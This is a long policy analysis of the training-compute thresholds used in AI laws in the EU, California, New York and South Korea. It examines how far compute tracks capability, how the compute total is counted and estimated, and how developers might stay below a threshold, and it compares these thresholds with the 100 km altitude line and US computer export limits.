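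South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of systems whose total training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. Under the decree, the duties apply only to systems that reach 10^26 operations, use advanced technology and pose a significant risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and be ready to respond to accidents. The government can change the threshold by amending the decree, without asking the National Assembly to change the Act. This is close to the arrangement that *Legal Considerations* recommends.

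In the United States, federal action could override the state thresholds. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposed federal law that would displace many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and California continued to collect comments on its definitions in 2026.

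A federal definition could affect California even if it left SB 53 in place. The California Department of Technology's recommendations must align with any definition in federal law or regulations, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. A number the federal government chose for another purpose could therefore become the recommended number in California, although the state legislature would still have to vote for it.

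In all of these laws, the number stays the same if the responsible body does nothing. The table shows these laws as of early December 2026.

| Law | Compute threshold | Who can change it | Timetable | Revisions to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | When necessary; no deadline | None known |
| US executive order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Department of Commerce | Regular updates as needed | None before Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
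| California SB 1047 | 10^26, plus $100 million in training costs | State agency for the compute figure; legislature for the cost | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | Never in force (vetoed) |
| California SB 53 | 10^26; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Legislature, after a recommendation from the Department of Technology | Recommendation by 1 January 2027, then yearly | None known |
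| New York RAISE Act | 10^26; large developers are those above $500 million in revenue | Legislature | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Second test changed before taking effect; 10^26 kept |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus tests of technology and risk | Government, by presidential decree | In force since 22 January 2026 | None known |

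## Does a fixed amount of compute keep its meaning as AI changes?

A fixed amount of training compute doesn't keep its meaning for long. A model trained with 10^25 operations today can do more than one trained with 10^25 operations in 2023, but it is further behind the leading models of its time. A threshold meant to catch a dangerous capability would therefore have to fall, while one meant to catch the largest models would have to rise. At current rates, two such thresholds that started at the same number would have to be thousands of times apart within three years.

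### The case for a rough filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter. They argue that it tends to rise with capability, is easy to estimate and check, and is hard to game. With a given training method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker and therefore usually less risky model. Test scores are easier to manipulate, because a developer can lower a model's score on one test without making the model much less capable.

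Regulators in other fields already use filters of this kind. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the systemic risks they create, although a large audience doesn't prove that a platform does harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full ecological risk assessment. Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder measures should carry lighter duties, so they would use compute mostly to trigger notification and testing.

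Sara Hooker's 2024 paper, the best-known criticism of this idea, called fixed thresholds shortsighted and argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised some relevant problems but paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. Mistakes are acceptable when a threshold is used as a first filter, because someone looks more closely at whatever it catches.

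That reply works for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers lose some time and money on tests. It doesn't work for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody looks at them more closely. Heim and Koessler answered that other laws would cover some of those models, and that if the link between compute and risk weakened, it would probably do so gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

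The link has since weakened faster than they expected. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match. In February 2026 Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

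*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that led to California's SB 53, accepts the practical advantages of training compute but advises against using it alone. One reason, unrelated to technical progress, is that compute doesn't show how a model is distributed or how many people come to use it. SB 53's revenue test partly addresses this, since a company with revenues above $500 million probably has many customers.

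### Compute at the frontier and below it

Some of the disagreement is about facts, and a large study of language models suggests that each side is right about a different group of models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. It estimates each model's compute using a rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token. It then separates the effect of compute from the effects of release date, developer and anything specific to the individual model.

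Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 percent of the differences in score. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2 (an increase of 0.79 in the natural logarithm of the odds). A model that would score 50 percent with 10^25 operations would therefore be expected to score about 69 percent with 10^26.

Compute efficiency also varied among models from the same developer and period, with those at the 90th percentile 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The American threshold is only ten times the European one, so an efficient model trained with 10^25 operations could outscore an inefficient one trained with 10^26.

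Compute mattered much more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, to its compute. For GPT-4.5, the best in their last period, the share was 88 percent. The second figure may be too high, because their figures put GPT-4.5's compute at nearly 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B, while Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 implies less than 100 times.

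At lower scores, the compute needed to reach a given score fell quickly. In January 2023 a major developer needed about 10^23.1 operations to score 15 percent, adjusted for lucky guesses. By the end of the period another major developer had reached the same score with 10^21.4, a reduction of about 50-fold. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

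Compute is therefore a fairly good way to identify the leading models, but a poor guide to what other models can do. This supports Heim and Koessler if the aim is only to identify the leading models, but catching every model with some dangerous ability is a different aim, and there the results support Hooker. However, the study's data end in March 2025, so they include few reasoning models, and a multiple-choice test measures knowledge better than it measures danger.

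### How many models are above the thresholds?

No complete public count for late 2026 seems to exist. Epoch AI's latest list appears to date from mid-2025 and contains 33 models above 10^25. Epoch AI describes its estimate as high-precision for only nine of them. Eight have no figure, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It could not rule out another 22, so the true number at the time may have been as high as 55.

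Two models on the list have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch AI calls the Claude figure speculative and thinks the model could have used as little as 5 × 10^25. Grok 4, which is not on the list, had the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26. The leading models may well have passed that by now. In November 2026, David Sacks said 10^25 was about a hundredth of the leading models' compute, which implies that they used around 10^27.

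In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that the total computing power AI companies would use would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assigned 40 percent of that total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

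Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among individual models. Between 2017 and 2023, models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest model typically accounted for about 90 percent of the total, and models that used between a hundredth and a tenth as much accounted for about 9 percent. They assumed that this pattern would continue. They varied the largest model's share between 5 and 50 percent, because a smaller share leaves room for more models of similar size. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models at the end of each year and the range that contains 90 percent of the results.

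| End of year | Forecast above 10^25 | Forecast above 10^26 | Epoch AI's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 24 above 10^25 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | Mid-2025: 33 above 10^25, 2 above 10^26 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | No public count found |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |

In mid-2025 the forecast was close to Epoch AI's counts. The midpoint between its medians for 2024 and 2025 is 34 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had found 33. For 10^26 the midpoint is between 3 and 4, and Epoch AI had found two. But this is an easy test, because Kumar and Manning published in April 2025 and already knew of about 30 models above 10^25. Their method also reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted it to data from those years.

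Kumar and Manning's figures for 2026 are harder to check. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, which is consistent with the roughly 32 new ones their forecast implies for the year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 under more extreme assumptions about investment. Kumar and Manning's median is 24. Both forecasts use the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. Less prominent models are often missing from that database, so both forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high.

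If the forecast is about right, more than three times as many models exceed the European threshold now as did two years ago. About as many exceed the American threshold now as exceeded the European one then. The number of models that regulators have to supervise is different, because some developers don't sell in Europe or the United States, and a company that modifies a large model may acquire duties of its own.

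### More capability from the same compute

The gradual improvement Hooker had in mind is a rise in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method lets developers reach the same test score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Researchers usually measure this by choosing a score, finding the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and calculating how quickly the compute needed fell.

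Estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it at two- to sixfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling price of running openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

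In October 2026, Tadepalli (2026) found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress still disagreed by an order of magnitude. The paper examined whether AI systems could speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips or researchers. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all other inputs combined.

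The disagreement is partly due to a lack of data. Many developers don't publish their training compute, and a test stops being useful once most models do well on it, so researchers often have only a few data points for fitting a trend line. Ho mentions one such line that implied a 30,000-fold improvement a year, and accepts that one of his own published estimates may have been up to nine times too fast.

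The estimates also measure different things. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. The least compute that any developer needed for that score fell much faster. A legislature that wants to catch the first small model with a dangerous ability should pay more attention to this minimum than to shared progress, because a single developer can create the danger.

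The rate may also depend on a model's size. In experiments Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements also bring larger gains at larger scales, some of the measured progress comes from using known methods in larger training runs, and the compute needed by small models falls more slowly than the usual estimates suggest. But the largest of these experiments used about 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of the European threshold.

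### Training after the main run

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute, a reversal of the usual relationship. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If GPT-5 had continued the trend of earlier versions, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 operations and occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Reinforcement learning offered similar gains with much less compute. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at roughly 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that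 is correct, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the summer of 2025, fell below the threshold of 10^26 that California adopted a few weeks later.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because post-training usually added about 1 percent. But Transformer reported that by late 2025 the resources needed for effective post-training had grown so much that their cost was becoming comparable to that of pre-training. The recommendation has therefore dated badly, and the EU's decision to count both now looks better.

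An operation spent on post-training can add much more capability than one spent on pre-training, so counting every operation equally is still a problem. Heim and Koessler cite research from 2023 in which improvements after pre-training were worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to pre-train could perform like one that took 10^26. Even if post-training added 14 percent to the model's compute, the total would still be well below 10^25.

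Developers may have returned to larger pre-training runs since then. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, but no public compute figure confirms that it did.

### Thinking for longer

Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs. A user can often get a better answer by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt, and neither method changes the model's training compute.

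*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute threshold depends on training compute and that none attaches duties to inference. In its example, a capability takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if the model makes up the difference with more inference. These figures are illustrative, but a gap of that size would put the model below both thresholds.

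DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how little compute this takes compared with training. At two operations per token for each of its 49 billion active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about

2 × (49 × 10^9) × 1,000 ≈ 10^14 operations

Suppose a user has the model attempt the same problem 100 times and lets it write 100,000 tokens of reasoning each time. The total rises 10,000-fold to about 10^18 operations, which is still a ten-millionth of the roughly 10^25 used to train the model.

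*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. This is sensible, but a legislature couldn't do it by adding inference compute to training compute, since 10^18 is negligible next to 10^25. It would have to decide how much inference to assume for each task, and the developer doesn't know before training how long users will let the model run.

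The issue is growing in importance. The world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But extra inference still requires a trained model, and *Beyond Training* still considers training compute a useful way to identify models that may be highly capable. A training threshold can't, however, regulate how people use a model afterwards.

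### Learning from a larger model

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The large model has already found patterns in raw data, which takes a lot of compute, so the small one can learn from cleaner examples. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from, with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute.

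A threshold of 10^26 would cover a large model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. At DistilBERT's ratio, training a small copy would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold. Modern language models may not distil as well as DistilBERT, particularly on hard tasks. But Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft is known for its Phi models, which are trained largely on text generated by other models.

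The EU AI Act partly accounts for small models trained on a larger model's output. A recital, which Heim and Koessler quote, counts the compute used to generate artificial training data towards a model's total. It doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model, although most of the small model's ability comes from that training.

The original threshold is still useful despite distillation, because somebody has to train the large model first. A regulator who examines that model learns early what smaller ones may soon be able to do, but not who will have those capabilities next.

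### Two thresholds that start together

Suppose that in December 2026 a legislature adopts a threshold of 10^26 operations for two purposes. It wants to cover any model with a certain dangerous capability, which at that time takes 10^26 operations of training to achieve. It also wants to cover the few models closest in training compute to the largest, and 10^26 is low enough to include them.

If the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor g each year, the threshold for the capability has to fall equally fast. After t years it should be

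10^26 ÷ g^t

The threshold for the largest models has to rise with the largest training runs. These have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four- to sixfold, by Epoch AI's estimate. After t years it should be

10^26 × 5^t

The table uses g = 3, which is near the low end of the published estimates, and g = 10, which is Ho's best guess.

| December | To catch the largest models | To catch the capability, g = 3 | To catch the capability, g = 10 |
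|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 2029 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

By December 2029 the two thresholds should be about 3,400 times apart if g is 3, and 125,000 times apart if g is 10. If a legislature leaves the number at 10^26, the law covers many models that are far behind the frontier and misses smaller ones that have the dangerous capability.

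Slower progress would not rescue the single number. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI suggests that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Suppose it drops to 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing, and that g is only 2. After three years the thresholds should still be about 125 times apart:

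2.5^3 × 2^3 ≈ 15.6 × 8 = 125

The real calculation would be more complicated, because the danger from a capability can change. Heim and Koessler note that society can adapt, for example through better-prepared institutions, and that regulators may find that models above a threshold are less risky than they feared. Either would be a reason to lower the compute threshold for that capability more slowly, or even to raise it.

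A threshold can also fall only so far before it stops being useful. Assuming cheap chip rental, Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024. At the same prices, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which a university department could afford. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025, so a threshold at that level would no longer spare small developers or save regulators much work. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls based on compute would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

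The altitude line has kept its meaning because the atmosphere stays where it is and better vehicles hardly move the boundary. If the largest training runs grow fivefold, a threshold meant to match them must also rise fivefold, which is like the FAI moving its line from 100 to 500 km. The FAI took at least five years to decide between 80 and 100 km. At the current rate, the largest training runs would grow about 5,000-fold in that time.

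## Who measures the quantity, and can the line be avoided?

Anyone with the right equipment can measure a spacecraft's altitude without its operator's cooperation, but only the developer can directly measure a model's training compute. Outsiders' estimates are often too rough to show which side of a threshold the model is on. A developer close to the threshold also has a reason to stay below it, or to appear to. There is no good evidence that developers do this, but the public figures are too poor to reveal it if they did.

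### Proving 100 kilometres

The FAI requires the person claiming a record to prove it. Under the 2009 edition of the FAI's Sporting Code, the claimant submits a file containing the original flight plan and details of the actual flight. An appointed official reports the time of take-off to the nearest second and its place to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, and confirms the identity of the craft and its commander. The file must include similar evidence for the landing. The country's air-sports authority must approve the instruments used to measure the claimed figure, and the file must describe them and include calibration data approved by a national laboratory.

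The code also defines altitude exactly:

h = r − a + (a − b)·sin²φ

Here r is the craft's distance from the centre of the Earth, φ its latitude, and a and b the Earth's radius at the equator and at the poles. The Earth bulges at the equator, so a craft 6,478 km from the centre is 100 km up over the equator but 121 km up over a pole. Without an agreed formula, two honest officials could disagree about a craft's altitude by more than the 20 km between the 80 km and 100 km lines.

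According to the code, the usual way to measure distances in space is to send a radio signal to the craft and time the reply. At 100 km the round trip takes two-thirds of a millisecond, and a timing error of a millionth of a second changes the result by only 150 metres. A second station can repeat the measurement. Radar doesn't need a reply from the craft, which is why Jonathan McDowell could use American tracking data to study the last orbits of old Soviet satellites.

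### Estimating compute from outside

A training run leaves nothing comparable for outsiders to measure. Once it is over, the evidence is the developer's logs and the bills for chips and electricity. If the developer releases the model's parameters, anyone can count them, but the parameters don't show how much data the model was trained on.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its researchers work when a developer publishes no compute figure. They prefer to count operations from the size of the model and its training data. Failing that, they multiply the chips' running time by their top speed, and then by the share of that speed the chips actually achieved, which is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. Suppose outsiders learn that a company used Nvidia H100 chips for a total of 7 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, so the most they could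 have done is

7 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25

At 30 percent of top speed, the total is 7.5 × 10^24, below the European threshold, and at 50 percent it is 1.2 × 10^25, above it. Outsiders have to guess the percentage, which the developer can look up.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be, with 90 percent confidence. The best are within a factor of 3 either way, the middle grade within a factor of 10, and the "speculative" ones, such as its estimate for GPT-4, within a factor of 31. For a figure of 2.1 × 10^25, a factor of 31 either way gives a range from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, which includes both legal thresholds.

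When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. On models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly placed the model above the European line. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because the computation they do while answering also raises their scores.

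The information needed for better compute estimates is scarcest for closed models, which include most of the leading American ones. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined the public record for 62 selected AI systems, which are not a full census. All 35 systems with downloadable parameters had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every one released in 2026.

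Open models are less well documented than this suggests. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases against a published transparency index, and only two met the index's standard for disclosing the compute used in the final training run. Comparing successive releases in the same family, they found ten cases where the later release no longer met a compute-related criterion and six where it met one for the first time. The two studies are compatible because parameter and token counts are enough for an estimate of compute but not for full disclosure.

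In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A company's total capacity limits how large any one of its training runs can be. But the largest developers have enough chips to pass 10^26 operations many times over, so this limit doesn't help determine whether a particular model crossed the threshold.

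Regulators also start from figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures or whether a company had reported all its training runs. The European Commission can demand documents, but those would still be the developer's own records.

### What counts towards the total

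Even a developer with perfect records needs to know which operations to count. For the AI Act, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a general rule that all compute contributing to the model's capabilities counts. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

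| Activity | Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Tests of the finished model; experiments that only teach the researchers something |
| Synthetic data (training data generated by a model) | Generating private data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
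| Other models | Training models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Training the larger model in distillation; training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |

The developer can estimate the total number of operations from its chips' running time or from the model's design, which are two of the methods Epoch AI uses. Every operation counts equally, regardless of numerical precision.

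The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 percent, in the developer's best judgement, and the developer must document its assumptions. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the guidelines' margin of error. With any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the model may be above the threshold even though its developer honestly believes it is below. If the FAI allowed the same margin, a pilot whose instruments read 80 km could have been anywhere from 56 to 104 km up.

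This margin does little harm when the threshold is used to identify leading models. The largest training runs grow by 30 percent in about two months, so the error is small compared with how far the threshold has fallen behind since 2023. The margin matters mainly to companies whose training runs are close to the threshold.

California's rules for counting are much shorter. Under SB 53, the total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. The definition contains no estimation method, margin of error or reference to synthetic data.

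### A model that crosses late

These details can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a company selling in Europe pre-trains a model with 9.0 × 10^24 operations. It spends 0.3 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data, of which it keeps a tenth, and 0.4 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The total at release is 9.7 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Six months later the company improves the model with another 0.5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning:

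9.0 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 10.2, or 1.02 × 10^25 operations in all

Under the guidelines, later development by the same company counts as part of the same model, so the model crosses the line after half a year on sale. If the company could leave out the discarded data, the total would be 9.93 × 10^24 and the company would have no extra obligations.

The company must estimate its total training compute before the main training run starts. If it already plans the later training at that point, it has two weeks from the estimate to notify the European Commission, possibly before it has trained anything. If it decides on the later training only after release, the two weeks start when it knows the total will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. The duties to assess and reduce risks begin when the model actually passes that threshold, and disputing the classification doesn't suspend them.

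If every figure is multiplied by ten, pre-training, fine-tuning and both rounds of reinforcement learning come to 9.9 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold of 10^26. Adding the computation used to generate the synthetic data brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. Whether the company is covered depends on whether generating data counts as training, which SB 53 leaves open.

If the later training does count, the company becomes a "frontier developer" when it decides to do that training, because the definition covers intended as well as completed training. It must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the modified version. Intention is a sensible test for catching large projects early, but it is harder to verify than a chip log, because a company could plan a smaller run and change its mind later.

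### When another company does the extra training

If a second company modifies the model and the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original, the Commission treats that company as the new version's "provider", the firm legally responsible for it.

Suppose the first company stops at 9.0 × 10^24 operations and a second adds 2.5 × 10^24. The modified model's training totals 1.15 × 10^25 operations, but the second company has used less than a third of the original figure and the first has done nothing further. On their face, the guidelines require neither company to notify the Commission. If the second company instead added 3.5 × 10^24, it would become the provider and have to count the original training too, for a total of 1.25 × 10^25. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification had changed the model enough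 to make the second company its provider.

The rule is stricter when the original developer keeps its figures secret, and a company that modifies the model can then take on duties it would otherwise have avoided. If the company knows the model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, it can use up to 2 × 10^25 on the modification before becoming the provider. If it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model in the systemic-risk class is a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24.

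California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". It therefore seems to exclude a company that lightly modifies somebody else's frontier model.

### Distilled models and divided runs

Distillation is harder to count. Suppose a large model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses 200 billion parameters for each token. It writes 5 trillion tokens of private text, on which the company trains a model with 20 billion parameters:

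Generating the text: 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24

Training the small model: 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23

Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the European threshold, because training the large model doesn't count. If the company published the text, the total would fall to 6 × 10^23. Publishing would also give the text to competitors, so few companies are likely to do it just to lower the count.

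Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* described in 2024 how a company might avoid the European threshold by using a large model to train a small one, then selling only the small one in Europe. The later guidelines may make this harder, since they treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product it sells. It is unclear whether training another model counts as such a use.

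Lawyers have also read the guidelines differently. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the original model's compute does count when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. This reading may rest on a passage that mentions distillation as one way a company continues developing the same model. But an annex to the guidelines excludes the original model's training compute from the cumulative total, even when the two count as the same model. The annex is more specific, so it is the better guide to the 10^25 threshold.

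New York's original RAISE Act had a simpler solution. It covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own computing cost was above $5 million, JD Supra reports, so nobody would have had to add the large model's compute to the small one's. The amended Act dropped the distillation provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

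When training is spread over several data centres, only outsiders have trouble measuring the total. The developer can add up the operations at each site, and both the European and the Californian thresholds apply to the total. But a company that rents out chips sees only its own share. If a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations equally among four suppliers, each supplies 2.5 × 10^25. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* pointed out in 2024 that a customer could split a run this way to stay below the level at which data centres would have to check their customers' identities. This is technically difficult, because the sites must keep exchanging changes to the model's parameters. A regulator could detect split runs by requiring suppliers to report smaller orders and adding them up itself, but this would mean more paperwork.

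### Who gains by crossing?

In both fields, someone who reports nothing is normally treated as being below the line. A pilot who reports nothing gets no record, so pilots have good reason to collect evidence, and the FAI checks it to stop them from exaggerating. An AI developer who reports nothing avoids extra duties unless the regulator finds out. The regulator therefore has to guard against figures that are too low, which is harder because the developer holds the evidence. The main deterrent in Europe is that the Commission can fine a company for failing to notify it, and can itself put the model in the systemic-risk class, with duties that date back to when the model crossed the threshold.

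The incentive to stay below the line varies among developers. A developer planning to train a model with 10^27 operations would have to cut its training compute by 99 percent to get down to 10^25, and would lose far more in sales than it saved in compliance costs. A company only slightly above the threshold has more reason to trim its training, but also a better chance of rebutting the presumption, because the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. In California, the heaviest duties also depend on revenue, which companies seldom want to understate to investors.

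Some developers have advertised how much compute they used. The American company Inflection announced in November 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 with 10^25 operations, a few weeks before the EU's negotiators agreed on that number as their threshold. By July 2024, it was the only model available in the EU that Heim and Koessler could list as officially reported to have crossed the threshold. Developers now publish less, but commercial secrecy would explain that just as well as the law would. They can also give a regulator a figure without publishing it. No developer seems to have publicly disputed an outside estimate to escape a legal duty.

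Several models fall just below 10^25. Besides DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Epoch AI mentions Yi-Lightning and two Meta models, Llama-3 70B and the video model Movie Gen. None of them is good evidence of avoidance. Meta also trained Llama 3.1-405B, using almost four times the threshold amount of compute.

Companies cluster just below other legal cutoffs. In France, where many labour rules begin to apply at 50 employees, economists have found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. British businesses also cluster just below the turnover at which they must register for value-added tax. Finding such a pattern requires accurate figures for many firms on both sides of the cutoff.

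Nobody has such figures for AI models. If ten developers had each stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations, estimates wrong by a factor of 2.2 would scatter their models between about 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 and hide the cluster. The European Commission receives notifications only for models that have crossed the threshold or are about to, so it would also have to ask for figures from developers below the threshold to find out whether they are stopping short.

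## What other ways are there to draw a cutoff and keep it current?

A legislature can let an agency revise the cutoff, tie it to a formula, regulate companies instead of models, or test what each model can do. American law has decades of experience with similar choices in computer exports, mergers and banking. Agencies revised the export limits often but seldom had good evidence for the changes. The formula for mergers has worked more smoothly, but it follows a public statistic, and no equivalent statistic exists for AI training.

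### Letting an agency revise the number

The United States had a computing threshold long before anyone proposed one for AI. The US government restricts exports of powerful computers because they can help other countries design nuclear weapons or break codes. The limit used to be a speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and selling a faster machine to a country of concern required a licence. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the limit back to 1992. The table shows the main steps. From 1996 the figures are for a group of countries that includes China, Russia and India.

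| Year | Speed above which an export needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 1999 (announced) | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) |
| 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 |

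Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose almost a thousandfold, close to doubling every year. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit, so the government would have been licensing ordinary office computers if it had kept that limit.

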